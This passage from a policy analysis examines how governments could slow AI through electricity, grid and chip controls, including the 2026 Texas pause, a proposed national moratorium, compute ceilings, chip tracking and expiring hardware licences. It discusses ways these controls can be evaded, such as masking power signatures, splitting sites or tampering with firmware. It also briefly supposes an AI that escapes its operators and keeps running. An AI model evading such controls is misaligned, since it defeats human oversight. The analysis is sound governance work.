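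Curtailment means that a grid operator or public authority orders a customer to use less power or none. The grid operator in Texas cut about 10,500 MW of demand at the worst point of a winter emergency in February 2021. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new customers of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the operator reduce their demand when it has to cut off customers. The operator can also tell large sites with enough backup generation to switch to it. Some companies accept curtailment by agreement. Google has contracted with American utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to 1 GW at critical times.

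These rules could give a false sense of control over AI. A data centre that switches to its own diesel generators has done what the grid operator asked, because it has stopped drawing public power, but its computing continues. An order meant to stop the computing would have to cover the generators, their fuel and any batteries, or require the company to shut down the servers.

Kazakhstan's state electricity provider fully disconnected cryptocurrency miners when its grid was under strain. To do the same to AI computing sites, a government would need to decide in advance who may order a disconnection, what evidence they need, how long the order lasts and how the company can appeal. Engineers would need to test that staff can open the breakers by hand, that backup power does not take over automatically, and that the servers do not restart the same job when power returns.

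Governments and utilities made all of these rules to protect supply, control costs or reduce environmental harm, not to control what AI can do.

### The Texas pause

In 2026 Texas showed how quickly a government can use the grid connection process to slow data centre projects. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking to connect, and no project could move forward until it was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, acted the same day. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, it stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on, and postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of large applicants.

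The audit covers each project's financing, ownership, power, water and effect on its neighbours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). None of the questions the article lists concerns what the computers will calculate. Abbott said he wanted affordable energy, a reliable grid and enough water, along with the jobs and investment that data centres bring.

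There was reason to worry about the Texas grid. Applicants had asked ERCOT, the grid's operator, to connect 474 GW of new demand, about 90% of it for data centres, while the state's record demand is a little over 90 GW. Much of the requested capacity was speculative. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed projects totalling 66.4 GW in the top tier of Batch Zero, its first group study of large connection requests, and excluded 302.2 GW from the study.

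The pause could delay about 300 large data centres, but many other projects fell outside it, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Some were in parts of Texas that ERCOT does not serve. Others planned to generate all their own power, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers that these projects might be exempt.

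On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The permit pause ended in mid-November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had. ERCOT had two reports due on 10 December, and the utility regulator planned to discuss them a week later.

Texas may also make its controls more permanent. The regulator and ERCOT have asked for more legal authority over large computing loads, including a register of data centres, according to Akin's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit*. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the regulator to seek wider powers when the legislature meets in January 2027. A draft standard contract would let officials audit a site and, in specified circumstances, let ERCOT reallocate the site's transmission capacity to others. These powers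 would matter more for limiting AI than another pause, because they would still apply after a customer had connected.

### The proposed national moratorium

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has slowing AI as one of its declared aims. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) cites warnings from heads of AI companies, AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, and fears about jobs and surveillance.

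The bill would stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres nationwide. A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 MW and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kW each. This second test does not depend on what the computers do, so it could cover a scientific supercomputer.

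Existing sites could keep running, but the moratorium's effect on them would depend on what counts as an upgrade. The bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so a court might decide that fitting newer chips is an upgrade. The moratorium would then come close to freezing the country's AI compute, and effective compute would grow mainly through better algorithms. Otherwise, companies could keep replacing old chips with faster ones.

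The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met three conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government reviews AI products before release to make sure that they are safe and effective.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres do not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They provide union jobs, and affected communities can reject them.

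Only the first of these directly concerns the safety of AI models. Congress could solve the safety problem and still have to keep the moratorium because of a dispute over electricity bills. The legislation would also require the energy department to publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre, and would let it inspect sites and demand documents. The reports would cover finance, power, water, noise and wages, but would not have to include a site's chips or the amount of computing used for training.

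In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Hodan Omaar (2026) accuses the sponsors of starting with a ban and then collecting fears to justify it. Omaar works for the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes the moratorium. She finds it inconsistent to distrust technology billionaires but rely on their warnings about AI. If safety were the real concern, she argues, the bill would focus on testing models and making companies more transparent. She would address high electricity bills through better rules for sharing grid costs.

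Her complaint about the mixture of aims is fair. Her alternative for safety, testing, is less complete, because a test can show that a model is dangerous without giving anyone the power to stop the next one. The bill also includes testing, since its first condition is federal review before release.

ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* objects more broadly that electricity use is a problem only when it causes some harm, such as higher bills or an unreliable grid. It also cites a forecast that data centres will account for less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. This is a good answer to concerns about the grid, but it does not address the concern that more computing makes AI dangerous, because on that view the harm comes from the scale of computing itself.

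In March, most lawmakers of both parties rejected a moratorium on AI data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The House version of the bill appeared in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The November elections improved the bill's prospects. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that voters in 13 states decided at least 50 local measures on data centres and nearly always favoured tighter limits. Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium after his party's losses, and on 17 November a group of House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

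The bill is still far from becoming law. Unless both houses pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' new Senate majority at 56 to 44. That is short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill, and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, whose administration has promoted data centre construction.

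Many critics of data centres also want milder measures. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) describes a Democratic package that would make data centres pay for the power and grid equipment they need. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which asks state regulators to consider similar rules for sites above 100 MW, but Senate Democrats blocked it. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition that wants accountability is not the same as one that would halt construction (*Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026).

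### What a power meter can reveal

Electricity meters are most useful for ruling out what a site might have done. Under the earlier assumptions for H100 chips, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP uses about 1,000 gigawatt-hours, so a site with those chips that used only 100 gigawatt-hours last year cannot have completed such a run in that time. Newer chips need less energy for the same calculation, so an inspector has to know which chips the site uses.

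It is much harder to tell what a site has done. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. In 2024, Meta reported that training its Llama 3 models had caused sudden swings of tens of megawatts. Inference usually handles many separate requests, so the ups and downs of individual chips tend to cancel out, and total demand follows users' daily patterns.

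| What the meter shows | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Swings of many megawatts within seconds | Training on many chips at once | A scientific simulation, or a fault |
| Steady high demand for weeks | A long training run | Bulk inference, cryptocurrency mining or many unrelated jobs |
| More demand by day than by night | Inference for human users | Ordinary business computing |
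| A sudden fall, then a return to the old level | A training run stopped and restarted | Maintenance, or curtailment |

A monthly bill would show almost none of these patterns, and a reading every 15 minutes would miss the fastest swings. An operator can also hide the patterns by using batteries or by running useless calculations on chips that are waiting for work. It might do so for innocent reasons, since the swings are bad for the grid. ITIF recommends an industry code that would have data centres smooth their demand and store energy on site. This would make the grid more reliable, but it would also remove one of the best outside clues that a site is training a model. Meters inside the site, between the batteries and the servers, could recover some of that evidence.

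Training and inference have also become harder to separate. A model that learns by trial and error first generates many answers, which is inference, and then adjusts its weights according to how good they were. From outside, a cluster doing this may look like one that is serving customers. If AI systems take over AI research, running them will also be inference, so an authority could correctly classify a cluster's load as inference and still not know whether the cluster was being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

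The grid company's meter may also measure several tenants' combined electricity use. To find out what each tenant is running, an authority would need the operator's records or controls in the chips.

### Private power, small sites and foreign sites

Behind-the-meter power is the most serious weakness of a limit enforced through the grid. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 46 planned data centres, totalling about 56 GW, that would generate their own power. That is more than fifty times the capacity of the New Carlisle site, the largest now operating. Companies will probably not build all of them, but even a quarter would put a large amount of computing beyond a grid operator's reach.

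Anger about electricity bills is leading politicians to push data centres to supply their own power. Trump has invited technology companies to commit to producing their own power, and Hawley and the Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed a law that would require data centres to have their own power source. These measures would protect households from paying for AI's growth, but grid operators would be unable to refuse or disconnect any site that no longer needs the grid.

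Other officials may still be able to restrict such a site. Gas turbines generally need an air permit, so a halt to environmental permits like the one in Texas could stop a project that the grid pause did not affect. An authority could also control the gas supply, or require government approval for any data centre above a certain size, whatever its source of power. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would cover these sites because it bans construction rather than grid connection.

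Operators can also split their computing among sites that each fall below a legal threshold. The table assumes that all the power at the threshold goes to computing equipment and that the H100s run as in the earlier calculation.

| Threshold | Where it comes from | H100s at one site | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | EU reporting duty | 350 | over 200 years |
| 20 MW | Moratorium bill | 14,000 | 5.7 years |
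| 50 MW | US environmental reporting bill | 35,000 | 2.3 years |
| 75 MW | Texas rules for large customers | 52,500 | 1.5 years |
| 100 MW | Ratepayer Protection Act | 70,000 | 1.1 years |

No single site just under these thresholds could train a very large model quickly on H100s, but fourteen sites of 74 MW have as much power as one of a gigawatt. Splitting a single training run among them is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging results over long distances, though Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Inference and small experiments are much easier to spread out because they need little communication between sites. An authority could discourage this by adding together all the sites a company owns or rents. The moratorium bill does so only for sites that are adjacent or "otherwise connected", and it also leaves that phrase undefined.

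A company can also build abroad, where the electricity regulator that refused it has no authority. ITIF (2026) objected to New York's statewide moratorium on the grounds that it would push investment overseas. If that happens, the government that imposed the limit slows AI less than it hoped and loses the chance to inspect the site or cut its power. Moving takes time because the company still needs land, power and permission elsewhere, but electricity rules alone can do little beyond causing that delay. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would therefore also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws.

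### Hospitals and banks on the same supply

Many companies rent space in shared data centres or use the same cloud provider, so a building that runs a dangerous AI system may also hold a hospital's records or process a bank's payments. A utility that disconnects the building shuts down those services too. Officials might therefore hesitate to order a disconnection, even in an emergency.

Cutting power would do less damage if AI servers had their own electrical circuits, so that staff could switch them off separately. Utilities could require this before connecting a new site and ask the operator to list what it can interrupt. Training is usually the easiest to stop, because developers regularly save a copy of the unfinished model and can resume from it. Inference may be part of a service that somebody needs immediately.

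A rule that protects whole buildings from disconnection because they host essential customers, such as hospitals, would give AI companies a reason to host a few. The rule should therefore protect only the essential customers' servers.

### A shortage of grid capacity is not a decision about AI

Data centres already wait for power because lines, substations and power stations take years to build. The delay probably slows AI, but nobody has chosen it for that purpose. A grid operator mostly checks whether its equipment can carry the load and whether the applicant can pay, so a company with an unsafe AI model and a complete application can connect before a careful competitor whose site needs a new substation.

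Queue length is also a poor measure of how much AI development the shortage prevents. ITIF notes that developers file speculative requests and ask for the same capacity in more than one place. In June, the head of the Texas utility regulator said that much of the load in the state's queue would never materialize.

A shortage ends when somebody builds enough equipment, whether or not AI is safer by then. ITIF wants grid operators to connect all kinds of projects faster, partly by automating their work, and many data centre developers would rather buy gas turbines than wait for a grid connection. If a government relied on the shortage to slow AI, the shortage could end just as models became more dangerous.

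However, the shortage makes conditions on connection more effective. A company that faces a wait of several years may accept inspections, interruptible supply or a separate circuit for its AI servers in return for power next year. Once it can get power quickly elsewhere, it has much less reason to agree.

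## Ceilings on computation and how chips and data centres could enforce them

A ceiling on computation can limit the total calculation used to make a model, measured in FLOP, or the speed at which an AI system runs, measured in FLOP/s. Either ceiling stays the same when a data centre's owner installs better chips, whereas an electricity limit then allows more computation.

Either limit alone leaves a large gap. A cap on total training computation limits the size of model a developer can train, however long the training takes, but the developer can still run the finished model on a million chips. A limit on running speed prevents that, but a developer could still spend years training an enormous model.

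*Keep the Future Human* combines the two, with starting ceilings of 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Anthony Aguirre mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. He argues that nobody could control it, so the United States and China should each decide not to build it and then agree on limits that both can check. He wants a numerical limit because rivals could argue endlessly about whether a model is too capable. He also expects that only a handful of large companies would need to be checked, since so few make the chips.

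When he proposed the ceiling on total computation in 2025, it was higher than the amount anyone had used to train an AI system. He accepts that a different figure might prove better as researchers learn how capability grows with computation. He calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The largest data centres can now reach the ceiling within weeks.

He would also require developers to report every model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which are below the ceilings, and would exempt systems at no more than a tenth of the ceilings from the strictest legal liability. The table converts these levels into hardware. The lower chip counts assume that H100s run at their maximum of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the higher counts assume that they reach 40% of it.

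| Level | Rate | H100s needed | Power for computing | Total | Time at a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 to 2,500 | 1.4 to 3.5 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 hours |
| Upper limit for lighter liability | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 to 25,000 | 14 to 35 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 days |
| Ceiling | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 to 250,000 | 140 to 350 MW | 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 weeks |

Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or only 100 of its newer B200s. Part of that tenfold difference probably arises because the B200 figure counts operations on shorter, less precise numbers. The technical standard he wants would have to specify how to count operations in different number formats.

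The rate ceiling is high. If a model needs two trillion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), a system at the ceiling could produce 50 million tokens a second, as much as 500,000 copies of the model each writing 100 tokens a second. Copies working together on one research project should share a single limit, because Aguirre applies it to connected networks and software, while copies serving separate customers are separate systems with their own limits. An inspector who can see only the chips would struggle to tell these cases apart.

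### What counts towards the total

Developers usually report only the computation used in a model's own training run. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* propose a much broader count that includes every earlier computation that could have changed the result. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has it write training data for a smaller model, and trains the smaller one with 10²⁵ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the count includes the large model's training.

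The broad count is partly an answer to the objection that training totals miss other sources of capability. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that thresholds based on training cost were already proving fragile, because new models such as OpenAI's o1 were shifting costs to inference. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, adds still more inference. Aguirre counts the answers that a model generates for practice as training, and his ceiling applies to all the computation that contributes to a given output, including the inference that produced it.

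This definition would also limit how long an AI agent can work alone. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that runs at the rate ceiling and keeps building on its own results would reach 10²⁷ FLOP after 58 days. The count leaves out earlier work once a person has significantly changed the input, so the agent could continue if somebody contributed to the project. This would be the kind of decision point that resource limits are meant to create, provided that a careless approval does not count as a significant change. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, however, the same agent could work alone for about 16 years.

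A count this broad is hard to check because an inspector can measure how much a cluster calculated but cannot see from outside which calculations influenced a particular model. Aguirre would therefore begin with quarterly good-faith estimates and demand cryptographic proof only later. Until then, the authority would depend on the developer's own records. The count also excludes trial models that people examine and discard, so a company could run any number of human-led experiments without using up a model's allowance.

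### Liability and licences below the ceilings

Aguirre expects that unless a ceiling is quite low, developers could stay under it and still build artificial general intelligence (AGI) capable of disrupting society. He defines AGI as a system that combines high intelligence, high autonomy and the ability to do many kinds of task. He would hold anyone who builds or operates one strictly liable, so they would pay for the harm it causes even if they had not been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

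A company could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, unable to do much without human involvement, or reliably safe and controllable. Aguirre hopes the threat of strict liability would deter companies from building AGI until they can make it trustworthy. He would also let judges order a halt to dangerous work.

He proposes licences as a slower but more thorough measure. They require a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level.

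| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in one of intelligence, autonomy and generality | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
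| Above either ceiling | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Liability is faster to establish than detailed regulation because a legislature could clarify it without first writing technical standards. The European Union's AI law took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for risks on that scale. Buterin would also start with liability, especially for the people who use AI, and would turn to hardware controls only if convinced that something stronger was necessary.

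### Following a chip from the factory

To enforce a ceiling, an authority must know who holds the chips. Under Aguirre's example timetable, the US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Within about a year, it would register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and require chipmakers to add controls. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other chipmaking countries to create an international agency, which could lower the ceiling if algorithms improved. If other countries refused to take similar steps, the United States could lift its pause.

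Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a fuller system, which they call a Compute Pause Button. They combine eleven mechanisms, mostly from earlier work by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and ask three things of each: who sets the rule, what prevents a violation and how an outsider would check. Tracking would work roughly as follows:

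1. Chipmakers report how many advanced chips they produce and give each one a cryptographic identity. Governments could also cap production, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does with yearly quotas for controlled medicines.
2. Sellers record each buyer and the declared use. Customs officers compare shipments with the register and seize undeclared chips.
3. Cloud companies verify the identity of large customers, ask what they plan to train and keep logs. They refuse customers who want more than a set amount of computing power without verification.
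4. Inspectors compare the register with the chips in each data centre, and the logs with what the operator declared.

Banks already have to check their customers in a similar way, and in 2024 the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failing to do so properly. Banks can see the sums they transfer, but a cloud company may see only part of a training run if the customer also uses other providers. A regulator would then have to combine the providers' logs to calculate the run's total computation.

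The US Congress is close to requiring some of this tracking, though its aim is to stop smuggling to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have reached forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

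The Chip Security Act is weaker than its name suggests. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among methods such as periodic audits and electronic location checks. The department would have a year to impose a requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill, and stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text does not require surprise inspections. Without them, an owner can move chips before inspectors arrive.

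The committee's version also does not require chips to have a remote off switch. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Act, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. An earlier draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Act would therefore help an authority find chips abroad but not disable them, and it would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

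The chip industry's American trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but its own products are now better evidence that tracking is possible. On 30 November it said that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, software that already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

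Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location partly from how long messages take, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a message within ten milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so that another machine cannot reply in its place. Timings from several stations can narrow down the location, but a slow answer may only mean that the network was busy.

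The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, says that working prototypes of location verification exist on H100s, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also reports demonstrations on them. Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres, according to the sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Tracking a chip to a country therefore looks feasible, but it is less clear how reliably this would work on millions of chips whose owners might want to deceive the checker. Nvidia's system also covers only a small part of the world's AI chips.

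A chip's location also does not show who is using it, because a customer can rent it from another country. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November begins to address this. Some overseas data centres now need a licence before they use advanced chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

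### Permissions that expire

A register and inspections can show that somebody broke a limit, but by then the training run may be over. A control inside the chip could stop the run while it is happening.

In the simplest version, the chip counts its own operations and stops, or slows sharply, when it has used up its licensed amount. To continue, it needs a new licence with a digital signature that only the authority can produce. The chip checks the signature itself, so the operator can deliver the licence on a storage device to a site with no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues call this offline licensing.

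An H100 chip at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 2.4 × 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) a week. If each licence covered that amount, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at a one-gigawatt site would need six licences per chip. After the run began, the authority would have five chances to stop it by withholding the next licence.

Chips with an expiring licence stop unless somebody decides to renew it, whereas an ordinary kill switch works only if somebody notices a danger, decides to act and gets a signal to the chips. An AI system that had escaped its operators' control therefore could not keep running on the licensed chips merely by cutting off communication. The disadvantage is that a technical failure at the authority, or a disagreement among its members, could also stop useful services.

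A simple counter cannot distinguish a hospital's model from a forbidden training run. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors it. Whenever the chip passed on a partial result, the processor would attach a record of the computation used to produce it. Adding up these records from the start of training would give the total computation used to train the model, even if thousands of chips had shared the work. This could automate much of Aguirre's count.

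Another design, model locking, deals with theft and early release. The chips encrypt a model's weights during training, and only authorised chips can run the model until an outside body provides a key. The developer could still misuse the model internally.

### Limits on the links between chips

Large training runs depend on constant communication between chips, so Aguirre suggests limiting cluster size by giving each chip a list of the others it may exchange data with. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of maximum speed would take about 79 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. It could still serve customers or run small experiments, so the limit would restrict large training runs far more than ordinary use.

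The weakness is that separate sets might work together over slower connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which distributed training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the communication capacity previously needed. They conclude that limits on links will become less useful and should only be used alongside measures that count total computation. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models by July 2026. But developers with plenty of tightly connected chips have had little reason to train this way, and a limit on links would give them more reason to.

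### What exists, and what chips already in use lack

The estimates in the table are from September 2025. Firmware is the basic software built into a device.

| Control | What exists | Estimated time to develop | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Products, and prototypes on H100s | Already in use | Depends on the method |
| Expiring licences in firmware | A design for AI chips, though Intel can activate features on some processors remotely | Within a year | Low |
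| Limits on links between chips | A design that could partly use existing network equipment | Less than a year | Medium |
| Model locking | A design | One to five years | High, with secure hardware |
| Sealed module with a FLOP limit | A concept | Several years | High |

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of his scheme, and points out that Apple can lock stolen devices remotely. Al Ramiah and colleagues agree that firmware updates could add licensing to existing chips, but warn that well-funded groups might tamper with it. Firmware might therefore be enough to enforce a limit on companies that mostly obey the law, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement between rival governments, because each would expect the other to have experts try to defeat it.

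Chips with stronger controls would take years to replace those already in use. If the world's AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had the controls, chips without them would still provide an eighth of the total after three years. The chips sold through 2025 are equivalent to about 29 one-gigawatt sites of H100s, so inspectors would have to keep watching old chips even after they became a small share of the total.

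### Who signs

In *d/acc*, Buterin proposes hardware controls that would let the world cut its available compute by about 90 to 99% for one or two years in a rare emergency, to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only with weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt, which is one reason he does not aim for 100%.

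With the exponent of 0.70 inferred from the AI Futures Project's estimate, two years with a tenth of the compute would produce about as much research as five months at the normal rate, and two years with a hundredth would produce about as much as one month. But if the world's compute doubled every year, chips with the new controls would take more than three years to make up 90% of it and almost seven to make up 99%. So the proposal would work only if manufacturers began installing the controls long before the emergency.

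Whoever issues permissions could gain enormous power, because they could shut down a competitor, a political opponent or a whole country's AI services. Buterin tries to prevent this by making the signatures the same for every device, so the three bodies can't let one machine run without letting them all run. This protects an unpopular company or country from being singled out, but it also means the signatories can't stop a dangerous training run without stopping a hospital's AI as well. His scheme therefore suits a short emergency better than years of gradual pacing. Because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could halt the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign.

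Licensing individual chips is more selective but easier to abuse. Aguirre suggests that a chip could require signatures from a set number of authorities in a larger group. If it needed three out of five, two authorities could neither block the chip nor authorise it on their own. He admits that his scheme looks much like nationalising computation within a country, but prefers it to governments and AI companies merging to control the most powerful models. Requiring several signatures reduces the risk of abuse by one authority, but is less effective if the authorities are allies or if someone steals their keys.

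### A threshold that has to move

A fixed ceiling also limits capability less as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability fell 2.5-fold a year, an authority would have to lower a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁵ FLOP, Aguirre's starting level for reporting, within about five years to keep capability constant.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly review the threshold, informed by broad tests of what models can do, so that they could lower it when a model matched the previous best performance with less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can already update the compute threshold in the EU's AI law without full parliamentary approval. Quick revisions would still be hard politically, because each would forbid training that had been legal the day before, and companies that had bought chips for it would have reason to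 fight the change.

### Privacy and consumer hardware

Many critics say that tracking chips would lead to a surveillance state, and they have said this about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Under the plan, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, either government could halt the work on the chips.

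In his July 2026 reply in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares these rules to American law on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Companies that make or dispense those drugs also have to register, keep them secure and submit to inspections. He concedes that the drug rules cause tiresome paperwork and occasional serious shortages, but says they have not turned the country into a dictatorship. He expects chips to be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories, and guesses that regulation would raise chip prices by a few percent. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check their customers and their customers' customers, and that hardly anyone complained about lost freedom.

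The comparison with drug regulation helps answer the fear of surveillance. A government would learn little about private citizens from a registry of data centres, and Aguirre's proposal would give overseers usage measurements without direct access to data or models. The most reliable controls would monitor what a chip is doing more closely, however, so designers would have to show that the receipts do not expose companies' or patients' data. The comparison is less reassuring about concentrated power, because an overseer might be able to switch off many chips at once, and no drug regulator has that power over pharmacies.

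Alexander sees little need to regulate phones and laptops for now. An H100 costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices do not contain one, and ordinary chips are inefficient for training even in large numbers. Plan A estimates that a developer would need to link 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer hardware seemed on track to roughly double, Plan A would redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, limit their numbers with tradable permits, or both.

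He does accept one clear loss of freedom. After 2030, Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He suspects that by then companies might no longer be willing to give away such expensive models. The plan would also make developers publish their research, so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. But he worries that a government might adopt the ban without the publication rule.

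Cheaper hardware will weaken the argument that only a few large companies need to worry. At Alexander's price, a cluster at Aguirre's reporting level of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs about $40 million of H100s. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of AI performance fell by about 30% a year. If the price of computation alone fell that fast, the same cluster would cost just over $1 million after ten years. The authority would then have to monitor many more owners or raise the level, even though better algorithms would be making small clusters more capable.

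## Limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable

A ceiling on chips or electricity also restricts the services that run on them, including ones that few people want to stop. Another approach is to leave the data centres running but limit the share of their compute used to build more capable models. A company would keep all its chips but move most of them from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research.

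felipecalerof prefers a hard cap on research compute to data centre moratoriums or six-month pauses in training, which he thinks have serious drawbacks as ways to slow AI. A cap of this kind also covers experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, whereas a ceiling on any single training run leaves them alone.

The difficulty is finding out how a company divides its chips between training and serving customers, which can look alike from outside. The company therefore has to provide the figures, and someone else has to check them.

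### An account of every chip-hour

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. They call the checked accounts verified compute allocation disclosures.

A company would start by logging every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. For a research job, the log would also include the code, the datasets and links to any AI agents that started the job or that it started. For a customer request, the company would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the company later trains on the exchange. It would also keep the transcript, unless it has agreed with the customer not to.

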